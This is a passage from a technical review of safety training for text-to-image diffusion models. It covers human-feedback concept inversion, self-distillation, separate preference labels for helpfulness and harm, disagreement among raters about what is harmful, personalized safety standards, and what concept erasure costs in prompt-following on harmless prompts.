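*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, a later paper from the group that developed SDD, addresses the lack of human judgement. It replaces the word for the unwanted concept with a new "word" learned from people's ratings. The method, Human Feedback Inversion (HFI), has four steps.

1. The original model generates images from simple prompts that name the concept.
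2. People judge some of these images. For nudity, they answer yes or no. For less clear-cut concepts, such as bleeding or an artist's style, they rank several images by how strongly each one shows the concept.
3. A small network learns to predict these judgements from CLIP's description of an image. For rankings, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula on every pair. The paper calls its output a reward, but here a high score means more of the unwanted concept.
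4. The program takes the 50 highest-scoring images and learns a text vector, $v^*$, that makes the model draw similar ones.

The last step uses textual inversion, as the Concept Inversion attack does, but for defence. SDD then runs with $v^*$ in place of "nudity", both to generate the latents and in the loss, so the implied reward becomes $-\beta \log p(v^* \mid x)$. People's judgements now help define the concept to remove, while the unconditional model still determines what replaces it.

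For nudity, five people gave 650 answers about 450 images within three hours. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.50 or 0.67 depending on the formula, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The researchers warn that serious disagreement could spoil the learned vector.

They tested several removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, once with the concept's name and once with the learned vector. For nudity, they generated 5,000 images from the "[country] body" prompts and used NudeNet to measure the share of unsafe images and the share with exposed body parts. For bleeding, they used Q16 to classify images from I2P's shocking category. Each cell gives the rate with the name, then with the vector.

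| Method | Unsafe images | Exposed body parts | Shocking images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.18% | 32.14% | 65.77% |
| Negative prompt | 30.68% → 5.14% | 3.86% → 4.76% | 45.79% → 24.65% |
| SLD, strong | 58.08% → 42.98% | 9.84% → 15.58% | 46.14% → 29.56% |
| UCE | 32.30% → 14.76% | 7.36% → 9.32% | 61.80% → 53.27% |
| ESD-x, strength 3 | 14.32% → 4.18% | 2.98% → 3.30% | 51.17% → 34.35% |
| ESD-u, strength 3 | 4.44% → 0.80% | 0.48% → 0.46% | not tested |
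| SDD | 2.78% → 0.28% | 0.60% → 0.32% | 30.84% → 23.36% |

The vector reduced unsafe and shocking images for every method in the table except Forget-Me-Not, which trains the model to ignore the concept's word. But it increased exposed body parts for four of the six methods, including Forget-Me-Not. With SDD, all three rates fell and image quality hardly changed. FID on COCO captions improved from 17.36 to 17.02, while CLIPScore fell from 0.2658 to 0.2643.

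Part of the gain comes from simply using a learned vector. Learning it from random generated images instead of the highest-scoring ones raised SDD's unsafe rate by 1.74 points (about 90 images out of 5,000), to about 2.0%. Using the word "nudity" instead of a learned vector gave 2.78%, so human ratings account for roughly two thirds of the improvement.

Human judgement also changed what the model drew in place of the removed style. When SDD used the name "Vincent van Gogh" as the target, it removed his style partly by turning paintings into photographs, which made up 25.5% of the results. When it used the learned vector, the share of photographs fell to 5.1%, and a classifier recognised Van Gogh in 9.5% of the images instead of 20.6%.

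HFI brings people's preferences into self-distillation, but it compresses everything they objected to into a single vector. The tests for nudity and bleeding used automatic classifiers, so they don't show whether people would find the new model's images more acceptable.

### On-policy self-distillation

In 2026, several groups brought the two approaches closer together with on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from images it currently generates, as in online training. The teacher is a copy of the model with extra information, such as a better prompt or a score. It can then show how each noise estimate should change, whereas a score for the finished image measures only how good the result was.

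Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, describe a version in which the extra information is a corrected prompt. Suppose that a user asks for four brown monkeys and the model draws three. A vision-language model, the critic, notices the mistake and writes a more explicit prompt $r$. The program adds noise to the failed image, and the teacher estimates the denoising direction $v$ with the new prompt. The student, with the original prompt $c$, learns to match it:

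$$L = \big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, c) - \mathrm{sg}\big(v_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x_t, r)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

This loss has the same form as SDD's, with the corrected prompt instead of the empty one. The same calculation gives an implied reward of $\beta \log p(r \mid x) - \beta \log p(c \mid x)$, plus a constant. This reward favours everything in the corrected prompt, including details the user never requested.

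Li and colleagues observed this effect. Their critic turned prompts of about 10 words into descriptions of 22 to 25 words, and added a setting or lighting in 59% to 74% of cases. When they told it to put every scene in sunset light, the share of the student's images with sunsets rose from 2.2% to more than 80%, but the student followed prompts little or no better.

The solution is to write two versions of the critic's description, one with the correct number of monkeys and one with the number drawn. The student learns only from the difference between the teacher's two estimates, so the sunset largely cancels out. Sunsets then stayed below 4%, and prompt-following improved by 11.4 points on one model, Qwen-Image-2512. AlignGuard's "very positive" safe prompts could cause a similar problem in safety training.

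The extra information can also be a reward. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026), the teacher almost finishes generating an image, then predicts the final result. The method calculates how to change this prediction to raise its reward, and makes one slightly better version and one slightly worse. The student learns to move towards the better version and away from the worse one.

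These two versions work much like a preference pair, but they come from a single image and can differ from the prediction only by a set amount. Each round therefore has a definite target, as in SDD. But the next round starts from an updated teacher, so the changes can keep accumulating, as in preference training.

*Self-OPD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries several random next steps from a given step, finishes an image from each and scores the results, so it doesn't need to calculate how the score depends on each pixel. Training moves the student toward steps that lead to a better image than its usual choice and away from steps that lead to a worse one. The ideal distribution for each step is the student's current one reweighted by the exponential of the advantage, just as a reward reweights the reference model in preference training. The actual loss only approximates this target,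 because it uses only a few samples and gives the bad ones negative weights, while exponential weights are always positive.

In a related approach, *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate teacher for each skill, then trains a single student on its own images, guided by the teacher for the relevant skill. It measures the gap between student and teacher with a KL divergence, which reduces to a squared difference between their estimates, as in Concept Ablation. The student's GenEval score rose from 63 to 92, and its accuracy at drawing text rose from 59 to 94.

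These four papers mainly report results on visual appeal, prompt-following and legible text, not safety. The closest safety test is FlowErase-OPD, which reduced nudity detections on FLUX but used separately trained teachers. SDD has been tested for safety with and without human feedback, but its teacher has neither a corrected prompt nor a score for each image.

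## What does preference data do for content safety elsewhere, and whose judgement does it carry?

A preference loss teaches a model whatever judgement its pairs contain. For safety, that judgement has to cover at least how good an output is and how harmful it is, and these two criteria can conflict. Language model developers met this problem before image model developers did.

### Separate labels for help and harm

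*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of human comparisons collected for a language model. People chose the more helpful of two answers for one set, and for the other they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because a refusal is harmless but of little use. A reward model trained on only one set ranked the answers in the other less accurately than chance.

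A single overall label hides this conflict. Suppose ten people compare two pictures for the same prompt. Picture X is well drawn but explicit, and picture Y is clumsy but harmless. Five prefer X because it is better drawn, and five prefer Y because it is not explicit. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives both pictures the same reward, just as it would for two pictures that nobody could tell apart.

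Asking about quality and harm separately would recover the information that the single label lost. If nine of the ten people find X better drawn, its quality score is higher by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. If nine of the ten also find it more harmful, its harm score is higher by the same amount. A developer can then decide how heavily to weigh harm against quality without asking anyone again.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this separation in *Safe RLHF*. One network, the reward model $R$, learns from comparisons of helpfulness, and another, the cost model $C$, learns from comparisons of harmfulness. People also label each answer as safe or unsafe, and training pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Comparisons alone could not make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences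 between scores.

The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays at or below zero. With $c$ for the prompt and $x$ for the answer, the problem is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(c, x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(c, x)\big] \le 0.$$

To solve it, the program combines both scores with a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

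$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(c, x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[C(c, x)\big]$$

While the average cost is above zero, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. Once the average falls below zero, $\lambda$ shrinks and training concentrates on helpfulness. Ruan and colleagues' rule for choosing the preferred image uses the same combination, $R - \lambda C$, but with a fixed $\lambda$. In the two-picture example, the rule picks X if $\lambda$ is below 1 and Y if it is above 1.

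After three rounds of this training, human judges rated about 2.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to Dai and colleagues' test prompts as harmful, down from 53%, and the model also became more helpful. But the constraint applies only to the average, so a model could satisfy it with many very harmless answers and a few very harmful ones.

*SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the two kinds of label to video. It contains 57,333 videos for 14,711 prompts, and people compared 51,691 pairs of videos. For each pair, they first considered four aspects of helpfulness, such as whether a video follows its prompt and how attractive it is, and twelve categories of harm. They then judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Unlike a pair from AlignGuard's dataset, a SafeSora pair can therefore record that the more attractive video is also the more harmful one. The researchers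 used the data to train a classifier for harmful videos and to fine-tune a video diffusion model.

### Preferences that work against safety

Most preference data for images record only which image someone liked better. In Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind Diffusion-DPO and PickScore, users wrote the prompts. The operators removed users who generated sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, but many prompts for such images remain in the data. A user who asks for a nude figure will probably prefer the picture that shows one, and training on this choice rewards the model for producing an image that safety training is meant to prevent.

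The effect may extend to harmless prompts. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on 50,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts, with either PickScore or HPS v2 as the reward. They used DRaFT, the online method that backpropagates through a differentiable reward. The models trained on PickScore produced more NSFW images, even when the prompt did not ask for them, and more attractive ones.

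This evidence is weak because it is only a remark in an appendix, with no counts and no detector. Jena and colleagues also give no rate for the untrained models, so PickScore may have made the models less safe, or HPS v2 may have made them safer. Both rewards were used with prompts from the same source, so the reward is a more likely cause than the prompts. But PickScore and HPS v2 learned from different people, prompts and images, any of which could explain the difference. Counting flagged images from all three versions of each model, on the same harmless prompts, would settle most of this.

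The proposed mechanism is still plausible. Jena and colleagues prove that a model trained only to raise a reward, with no limit on how it may change, ends up producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. A reward model that scores bare skin slightly higher would then have a large effect, because training keeps pushing the score towards its maximum. The KL penalty in Diffusion-DPO restrains this drift but doesn't remove the underlying preference for bare skin.

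Some preference datasets were filtered or cleaned to reduce NSFW content. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the first Human Preference Score (HPS) from the chat history of a public Stable Diffusion channel. A user typed a prompt, a program returned up to four images, and the user sent one back for refinement. This gave 25,205 choices by 2,659 people over 98,807 images. The researchers removed potential NSFW images with the channel's own detector. For HPS v2, researchers used ChatGPT to clean up prompts from real users, which also reduced the NSFW content in the prompts.

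If filtering leaves few explicit images in a reward model's training data, the model learns neither to prefer them nor to reject them. Kumar and colleagues therefore had to steer the HPS v2 reward towards safety for SafeDiffusion-R1.

### Automatic judges of safety

If a reward model trained on taste can't judge safety reliably, a developer could use a more general model to compare the images. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MJ-Bench*. Each test item has a prompt and two images, one of which is known to be better in fit to the prompt, safety, image quality or freedom from bias. The model passes if it favours the better image.

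Small scoring models of the PickScore type did better than open vision-language models on prompt fit and image quality. Vision-language models did better on safety and bias, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their stronger reasoning. GPT-4o had the best average. The vision-language models were more accurate and consistent when they answered in words on a scale from poor to good than when they gave a number. These models are now more than two years old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But taste-based scores are weak on safety because of their training data, and a larger network would not fix that.

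To check whether better judgements lead to better image models, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned generators on feedback from different judges and had people compare the results. The human ratings led to similar conclusions.

*MJ-Video*, a 2025 successor by Tong, Wang and colleagues, extends the test to video. It divides the comparison into five aspects, including safety, and 28 narrower criteria. It also introduces a reward model that scores each aspect separately before combining the scores. As in Safe RLHF, safety has its own score, so a developer can see when an attractive video wins despite being harmful.

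All these tests treat one answer as correct. An automatic judge does well if it agrees with the people who wrote the labels, so it matters who those people were.

### Who decides what counts as unsafe?

In most of the safety training described so far, nobody looked at the individual pairs. AlignGuard takes its labels from the prompts, DUO from a nudity detector, and SafeDiffusion-R1 from a few short phrases. Human Feedback Inversion is an exception, but only five people judged its nudity images.

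Human judgement still enters these methods indirectly, because people chose the concepts for AlignGuard, decided which body parts NudeNet detects, and rated the photographs for Q16. Their choices apply to every user of the trained model.

One person's choice is a poor guide to another's, even in matters of ordinary taste. Wu and colleagues found that people could predict which image a user had picked 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. A trained classifier reached 43.5%. If people differ this much about which image looks best, they may well differ about which image is harmful.

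### How far people disagree about harm

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured this disagreement with the DIVE dataset. They defined 30 demographic groups by combining gender (women and men), age (18–27, 28–43, and 44 or over) and ethnicity (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). They recruited 23 to 25 people from each group and kept 637 raters after attention checks.

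The raters judged 1,000 prompts, each paired with one image. Of these, 450 concerned bias or hateful content, 300 sexual content and 250 violence. Each person saw about 50 pairs and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it. Every image received ratings from at least 20 of the 30 groups.

Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find prompts that made image models produce unsafe images. Five raters trained in a safety policy had already judged each entry, and Rastogi and colleagues favoured entries on which those raters had disagreed. Agreement would probably be higher for a random sample of generated images.

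The differences between groups were statistically clear but small. The table shows the probability that a member of one group gives a higher harm score than a member of another, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 above ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

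The gap between Black and White raters was the largest between any two ethnic groups. Raters of different genders and ethnicities disagreed less about what others would find harmful than about what they found harmful themselves.

Broad demographic groups can contain smaller groups whose members agree more with one another. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The value was 1.04 for the youngest raters as a whole, but about 1.4 for young Black raters and 1.3 for Black raters aged 28 to 43. After correction for the large number of comparisons, only the results for these two groups of Black raters and for Black raters as a whole (1.12) remained significant. There may be real differences in other demographic combinations, but the data do not establish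 them.

These differences affect which images a company would block. A typical safety review averages three to five ratings per image, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated reviews with panels of five. They compared panels drawn from a single group with panels drawn from everyone else, repeated this 100 times, and counted the images where the two usually disagreed. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that the other panels passed, or about 6% of all bias images. Panels of White raters usually passed 17 that the others flagged. In each type of content, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, while men flagged few that women passed.

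A company that recruits its reviewers mainly from one group would therefore judge most images as other reviewers would, but miss some harmful ones, mostly stereotypes and insults. Raters who belong to the group shown in an image may recognise an insult that others overlook.

### What trained reviewers and classifiers miss

DIVE also lets us compare the 637 raters with the usual judges of safety. The policy-trained raters, by majority vote, called 24% of the images unsafe. The automatic classifiers ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard flagged 25% and 34%. All three passed 51% of the images, including 307 of the 450 on bias, and all three flagged only 9%.

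For the comparison, Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two harm scores, then used the most common result for each image as the reference. All three judges missed many of the harmful bias images by this measure. They missed fewer explicit images, and the policy raters and LlavaGuard also did better on violence than on bias.

The way the images were selected exaggerates the policy raters' mistakes. Each image had six votes: one from the contest entrant, which always counted as "unsafe", and five from policy raters. The researchers first chose images with three "unsafe" votes, then images with two. In those cases only two policy raters, or one, had called the image unsafe, so the dataset was bound to contain many images that most policy raters had passed. The automatic classifiers played no part in the selection, so their failures to detect bias are better evidence of a weakness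 in the classifiers.

That blind spot would carry over into safety training. If a classifier fails to flag a picture of an ethnic stereotype, a model trained on pairs labelled by that classifier won't learn to avoid the picture, and a test that uses the same classifier will miss the problem too.

Collecting ratings from 30 groups is expensive, so Rastogi and colleagues tried to simulate the raters with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma vision-language model. Given the same instructions as the raters, the model produced scores that had almost no correlation with theirs (0.024). The correlation rose to 0.23 when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Asian women aged 44 or over. Adding examples of real ratings made no further difference.

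The improvement does not show that the model had learned what each group thinks. It was similar for every group, and the score without a description was so poor that almost any change to the prompt might have helped. Describing the wrong group to the model would test this. If the correlation stayed at 0.23, the description would only be improving the model's ratings in general.

### Conditioning the loss on a user

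A developer could respond to such disagreement by giving different people different models. *Personalized Safety Alignment* (PSA), by Lei and colleagues, comes close to this with one model that also receives a description of its user. The preference loss is that of Diffusion-DPO, except that the noise estimates depend on the user $u$ as well as on the prompt $c$:

$$e_\theta = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c, u) \rVert^2$$

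The training pairs come from Sage, a dataset of 44,100 high-resolution image pairs. Sage largely follows AlignGuard's method, except that the preferred image depends on the user.

| Prompt | User's attitude to the concept | Preferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Any | Safe |
| Unsafe | Banned | Safe |
| Unsafe | Allowed | Unsafe |

Suppression can vary between users for seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking content and propaganda. Lei and colleagues intend the model to suppress illegal activity, intellectual property infringement and political content for all users.

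The 1,000 users are fictional. A program sampled their age, gender, religion, and mental and physical health, and GPT-4.1-mini inferred what each would ban. One test profile is a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression who bans self-harm and sexual content. Another is a five-year-old girl with an intellectual disability who bans all seven categories.

A language model turns the profile into a vector. New attention layers, which run alongside the image model's cross-attention layers, combine this vector with the developing image. Training updates only these new layers. Each additional user needs about 16 kilobytes of storage, and generation is about 6% slower.

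Lei and colleagues tested five profiles, from L1, a man who bans only non-consensual content, to L5, the five-year-old. They retrained SafetyDPO (AlignGuard) on Sage. The table shows the inappropriate probability (IP) on Sage's unsafe prompts and CLIPScore on COCO captions.

| Model | IP, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | IP, SDXL | CLIPScore, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.505 | 0.580 | 36.04 |
| SafetyDPO | 0.430 | 0.465 | 36.13 |
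| PSA, L1 (most permissive) | 0.256 | 0.390 | 36.36 |
| PSA, L3 | 0.215 | 0.291 | 35.94 |
| PSA, L5 (strictest) | 0.203 | 0.096 | 34.30 |

On SDXL, the user's profile makes a large difference, and the strictest profile reduces IP by 83%. The profile matters much less on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the most permissive one achieves about four fifths of the strictest one's reduction, even though it allows nearly everything. So the smaller model mostly learned a general restraint that applies to all users.

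SafetyDPO may also be a weak baseline in this comparison. On I2P, the retrained version lowered the IP of Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 0.380 to 0.326, a far smaller reduction than Liu and colleagues reported for their own version. The comparison shows that PSA works well on this dataset, but it probably overstates PSA's lead over a well-trained model that applies a single safety standard.

IP counts every unsafe image as a failure, so it doesn't measure whether users get what they want. Lei and colleagues therefore also measured a pass rate. An image passes if it contains nothing the user has banned and still shows any allowed content that the prompt requested. On SDXL, PSA passed in 68.4% of cases, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, SafetyDPO with a language model that rewrote each prompt to suit the user. For profiles absent from training, the rates were 65.2% and 54.4%. PSA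 therefore still failed on about one image in three.

GPT-4.1-mini decided which images passed. Human experts agreed with it in 84% of 120 cases, so it seems a reasonable judge of whether an image follows a list of rules. In a second check, three experts reviewed 300 pairs of prompts and images and largely agreed with one another. They confirmed that the unsafe images showed the intended harm and that the rewritten prompts removed it. Neither check tested whether real people with these profiles would ban what GPT-4.1-mini said they would.

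The largest difference between two ethnic groups in DIVE was 0.57, so ethnicity is a weak predictor of how a person will rate an image. PSA's results are consistent with this. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pass rate was 22.1% for the unmodified model, 38.4% with only the demographic profile, 51.2% with only the list of banned and allowed categories, and 64.3% with both. Lei and colleagues themselves recommend that real systems let users state their limits instead of inferring them from demographic data, because inference could amount to stereotyping.

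### Levels between safe and unsafe

Instead of a profile for each person, a system can use a small number of graded standards. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a method that leaves the image model unchanged. When a generated image is unsafe, DiSCO adds words to the prompt and generates again. A language model suggests the words, and DiSCO keeps those whose images look most like 25 safe reference images and least like 25 unsafe ones.

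The graded version replaces the two reference sets with $L$ sets, one for each level of safety:

$$J = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \cdot \frac{1}{|P_l|} \sum_{x \in P_l} \cos\big(\phi(\hat x), \phi(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the new image, $P_l$ is a sample of reference images from level $l$, and $\phi$ turns an image into a CLIP vector. The weight $w_l$ is positive for levels the developer wants and negative for levels the developer wants to avoid. A service for children could give borderline images a negative weight, while a service for adults could give them zero weight.

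Zhang and colleagues tested only the version with two levels, which lowered the average share of adversarial prompts that produced nudity from 32.9% to 18.8%. They leave defining the levels and choosing the weights to future work. Borderline images might lose points even with a weight of zero, because a picture of someone in a swimsuit resembles the unsafe references more than a picture of someone in a raincoat does.

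The same idea would also apply to preference training. A developer could collect rankings over several levels of safety and train one LoRA for each audience, or vary $\lambda$ in $R - \lambda C$. Neither would need a profile of each user.

People can agree on such levels when the examples are clear. For DiSCO, three annotators sorted 562 images into safe, unsafe and uncertain. After Zhang and colleagues removed the 52 images that at least one annotator found uncertain, all three agreed on 81% of the rest, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.74. DIVE's figure of 0.24 comes from a different formula and a five-point scale, but it is probably lower mainly because DIVE sought out the kind of doubtful images that DiSCO discarded.

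### One standard or several?

The argument for varying safety standards between people is that any single threshold will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Lei and colleagues mention a medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy, an artist who works with dark themes, and a parent who wants stricter limits than most adults would accept. DIVE adds that averaging people's judgements is not neutral, because the majority can outweigh those who best recognise an insult.

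The first argument for a common standard is that no user's preference can justify certain material, such as sexual images of children. Lei and colleagues agree and propose a minimum standard that applies to everyone, whatever their personal settings. They also warn that a model that adapts to each user could confine people to pictures that confirm their views. Relying on user profiles is also risky because a child can claim to be an adult.

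The safety floor should depend on who suffers the harm. If an adult asks for a gory picture of an invented monster, it could mainly upset that adult, so their own limits are a sensible guide. A picture that mocks an ethnic group mainly harms other people, whatever the person who requested it thinks. Yet Sage treats hate and harassment as matters of personal tolerance, and its rule marks the unsafe image as preferred whenever the user allows the category. The judgement of the people depicted seems more relevant here than the user's, but none of these preference losses accounts for it.

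## What does safety training cost on harmless prompts?

Most people who use an image generator never ask for anything unsafe, but safety training changes the model for them too. The model may follow ordinary prompts less accurately or treat a harmless request as unsafe. Researchers usually check for such damage with FID, which compares a set of generated images with real ones, and CLIPScore, which compares each image with its prompt.

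### What FID and CLIPScore miss

FID is computed without the prompts, so shuffling the generated images among the captions would leave it unchanged. A model can therefore generate the wrong number of objects and keep a good FID as long as its images look real.

CLIPScore takes the prompt into account, but it reduces the whole picture to a single vector, and CLIP is poor at counting and at matching colours to objects. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which a safety-trained model missed a yellow beak or got the colours and number of some vases wrong, yet its pictures had higher CLIPScores than the original model's correct ones.

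### Asking questions about each picture

Yousaf and colleagues measured this kind of error with TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with Question Answering), which turns each prompt into questions about the picture. For "A small blue book sitting on a large red book", the questions might include "What colour is the small book?" and "Which book is on top?" The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

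The TIFA test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about six per prompt. Each model generated one image per prompt, and a vision-language model, Qwen-3-32B, answered the questions about it. TIFA originally used an older model to answer the questions, so these scores are not comparable with those in earlier papers.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the share of prompts that produced detectable nudity, averaged over four collections of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts in I2P. RECE and STEREO are concept erasure methods, and SAGE is Yousaf and colleagues' own method.

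| Method | Part changed | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SLD, medium | Sampling | 73.9 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| RECE | Denoising network | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| STEREO | Denoising network | 69.9 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| MACE | Denoising network | 62.6 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| SafeCLIP | Text encoder | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |
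| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| DES | Text encoder | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |

DES and AdvUnlearn block almost all the attacks. Both retrain the text encoder and leave the denoising network unchanged. AdvUnlearn trains the encoder against adversarial prompts. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduces DES, short for Distorting Embedding Space. For each unsafe prompt, DES finds the safe prompt whose vector is least similar, subtracts the direction for "nudity" from that vector, and trains the encoder to output the result for the unsafe prompt. It also trains the encoder to treat "nudity" like an empty prompt and to keep the vectors of safe prompts close to their original positions.

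Ahn and Jung reported that DES preserved image quality, with FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 improving from 16.57 to 15.44. FID also improved in Yousaf and colleagues' test, but TIFA fell by 4.7 points. DES lost 13 points on questions about food but only about 1 point on questions about spatial relations, while CLIPScore was nearly the same for every category. AdvUnlearn lost 19 points on counting, from 63.6 to 44.5.

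The evidence against CLIPScore is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Across the nine rows of the table, CLIPScore and TIFA correlate at 0.97, so they rank the methods in almost the same order. But a one-point fall in CLIPScore looks negligible, even though it goes with a fall of about four points in TIFA. CLIPScore also doesn't show which subjects have suffered.

FID is less reliable for comparing methods. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD-u had the best FID, 17.77, while SLD's medium setting had a much worse 24.02. But SLD's medium setting did better on ImageReward, a score from a model trained on human preferences, with 0.02 compared with −0.30 for ESD-u.

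### Prompts that crowd together

Yousaf and colleagues propose a cause for the loss in methods that retrain the text encoder. The denoising network receives the prompt only as the encoder's vectors, so if training moves the vectors for "three dogs" and "two dogs" closer together, the network has less information to distinguish the two prompts.

They measure crowding with the embedding spread, the average squared distance of the prompts' vectors from their mean. For $B$ harmless prompts with vectors $z_i$ of length 1 and mean $\bar z$,

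$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2, \qquad R_s = \frac{S_\theta}{S_0}$$

where $S_\theta$ is the spread after safety training and $S_0$ the spread before. A ratio $R_s$ below 1 means that the prompts have moved closer together. With only two prompts, for example, a rise in their cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0.7 reduces the spread from 0.20 to 0.15, which gives a ratio of 0.75.

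A second measure, neighbourhood overlap, measures how much each prompt's set of nearest neighbours stays the same. It is the number of neighbours that appear in both the old and new lists divided by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard similarity). If three of a prompt's five neighbours stay the same, the two lists contain seven different prompts in total, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

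Ordinary safeguards for harmless prompts don't prevent this crowding because they keep each prompt's vector close to its old position separately. Two neighbouring vectors can each move slightly and end up much closer together or further apart than before.

Under DES, categories with lower spread ratios lost more on TIFA (correlation −0.86), as did categories with less neighbourhood overlap (−0.90). Food had a spread ratio of only 0.68. These correlations come from eleven categories under one method, however, and the comparison between methods is less clear. AdvUnlearn's TIFA score was 8.5 points lower than DES's. Its spread ratio was also lower, as expected (about 0.72, compared with 0.80 for DES), but the two methods' overlaps were nearly equal (0.50 and 0.52).

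### Keeping the prompts apart

SAGE, short for Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization, tests the explanation more directly. It trains the encoder in the same way as DES but adds two terms to the loss. The first penalises the encoder only when the spread falls below its original value:

$$L_{\mathrm{spread}} = \max(0,\ S_0 - S_\theta)$$

The second loss term preserves the neighbourhoods of harmless prompts. For each prompt, the program finds the 15 nearest neighbours under the original encoder and computes the prompt's similarity to each of them under both the original and new encoders. The loss falls as the correlation between the two sets of similarities rises.

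Restoring the old neighbourhoods can also restore unsafe associations, because even harmless prompts have some similarity to "nudity". SAGE therefore adds the vector for "nudity" to each prompt's new vector before computing the new similarities. In a smaller test, removing this step raised the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack from 2.8% to 14.0%.

| Training | TIFA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
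| DES | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| DES with the spread term | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| DES with the neighbourhood term | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| SAGE (both terms) | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Either term alone recovers most of the lost TIFA score, which supports the idea that the arrangement of the vectors matters. The neighbourhood term recovers more than the spread term and almost reaches the original model's 76.3. Adding the spread term to the neighbourhood term lowers TIFA slightly but blocks a few more attacks.

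SAGE also did well on two other tests of prompt-following. On four of GenEval's tasks, it averaged 59.8, compared with 60.8 for the original model and 56.7 for DES. On 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words, it scored 53.0, compared with 56.1 for the original and 44.5 for DES.

The attack success rate of 1.2% may be slightly too low. Yousaf and colleagues chose 15 neighbours after trying seven values on a sample of the final test prompts. The rate showed no steady trend as the number of neighbours increased. It was 3.8% with 5 neighbours, 1.1% with 15, 3.3% with 20 and 1.4% with 50, so some of the advantage of 15 may be luck.

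Performance on harmless prompts also seems to drop more when the model is trained to suppress a wider range of content. When Yousaf and colleagues extended SAGE from nudity to violence, hate and other categories, its CLIPScore was 24.9, compared with 26.5 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. They don't report a TIFA score for this version, but the relation between CLIPScore and TIFA in the main table suggests a noticeable loss.

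### Does preference training have the same cost?

Preference methods such as AlignGuard and DUO train the noise estimates, so crowding in the text encoder can't explain any damage they do. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE does not directly apply to methods that leave the text vectors unchanged.

Methods that change the denoising network can also damage performance on harmless prompts. MACE lost 13.7 points on TIFA, and STEREO lost 6.4. Something similar to crowding might occur inside that network, for instance in the cross-attention layers that read the text vectors, but Yousaf and colleagues measured only the encoder's output.

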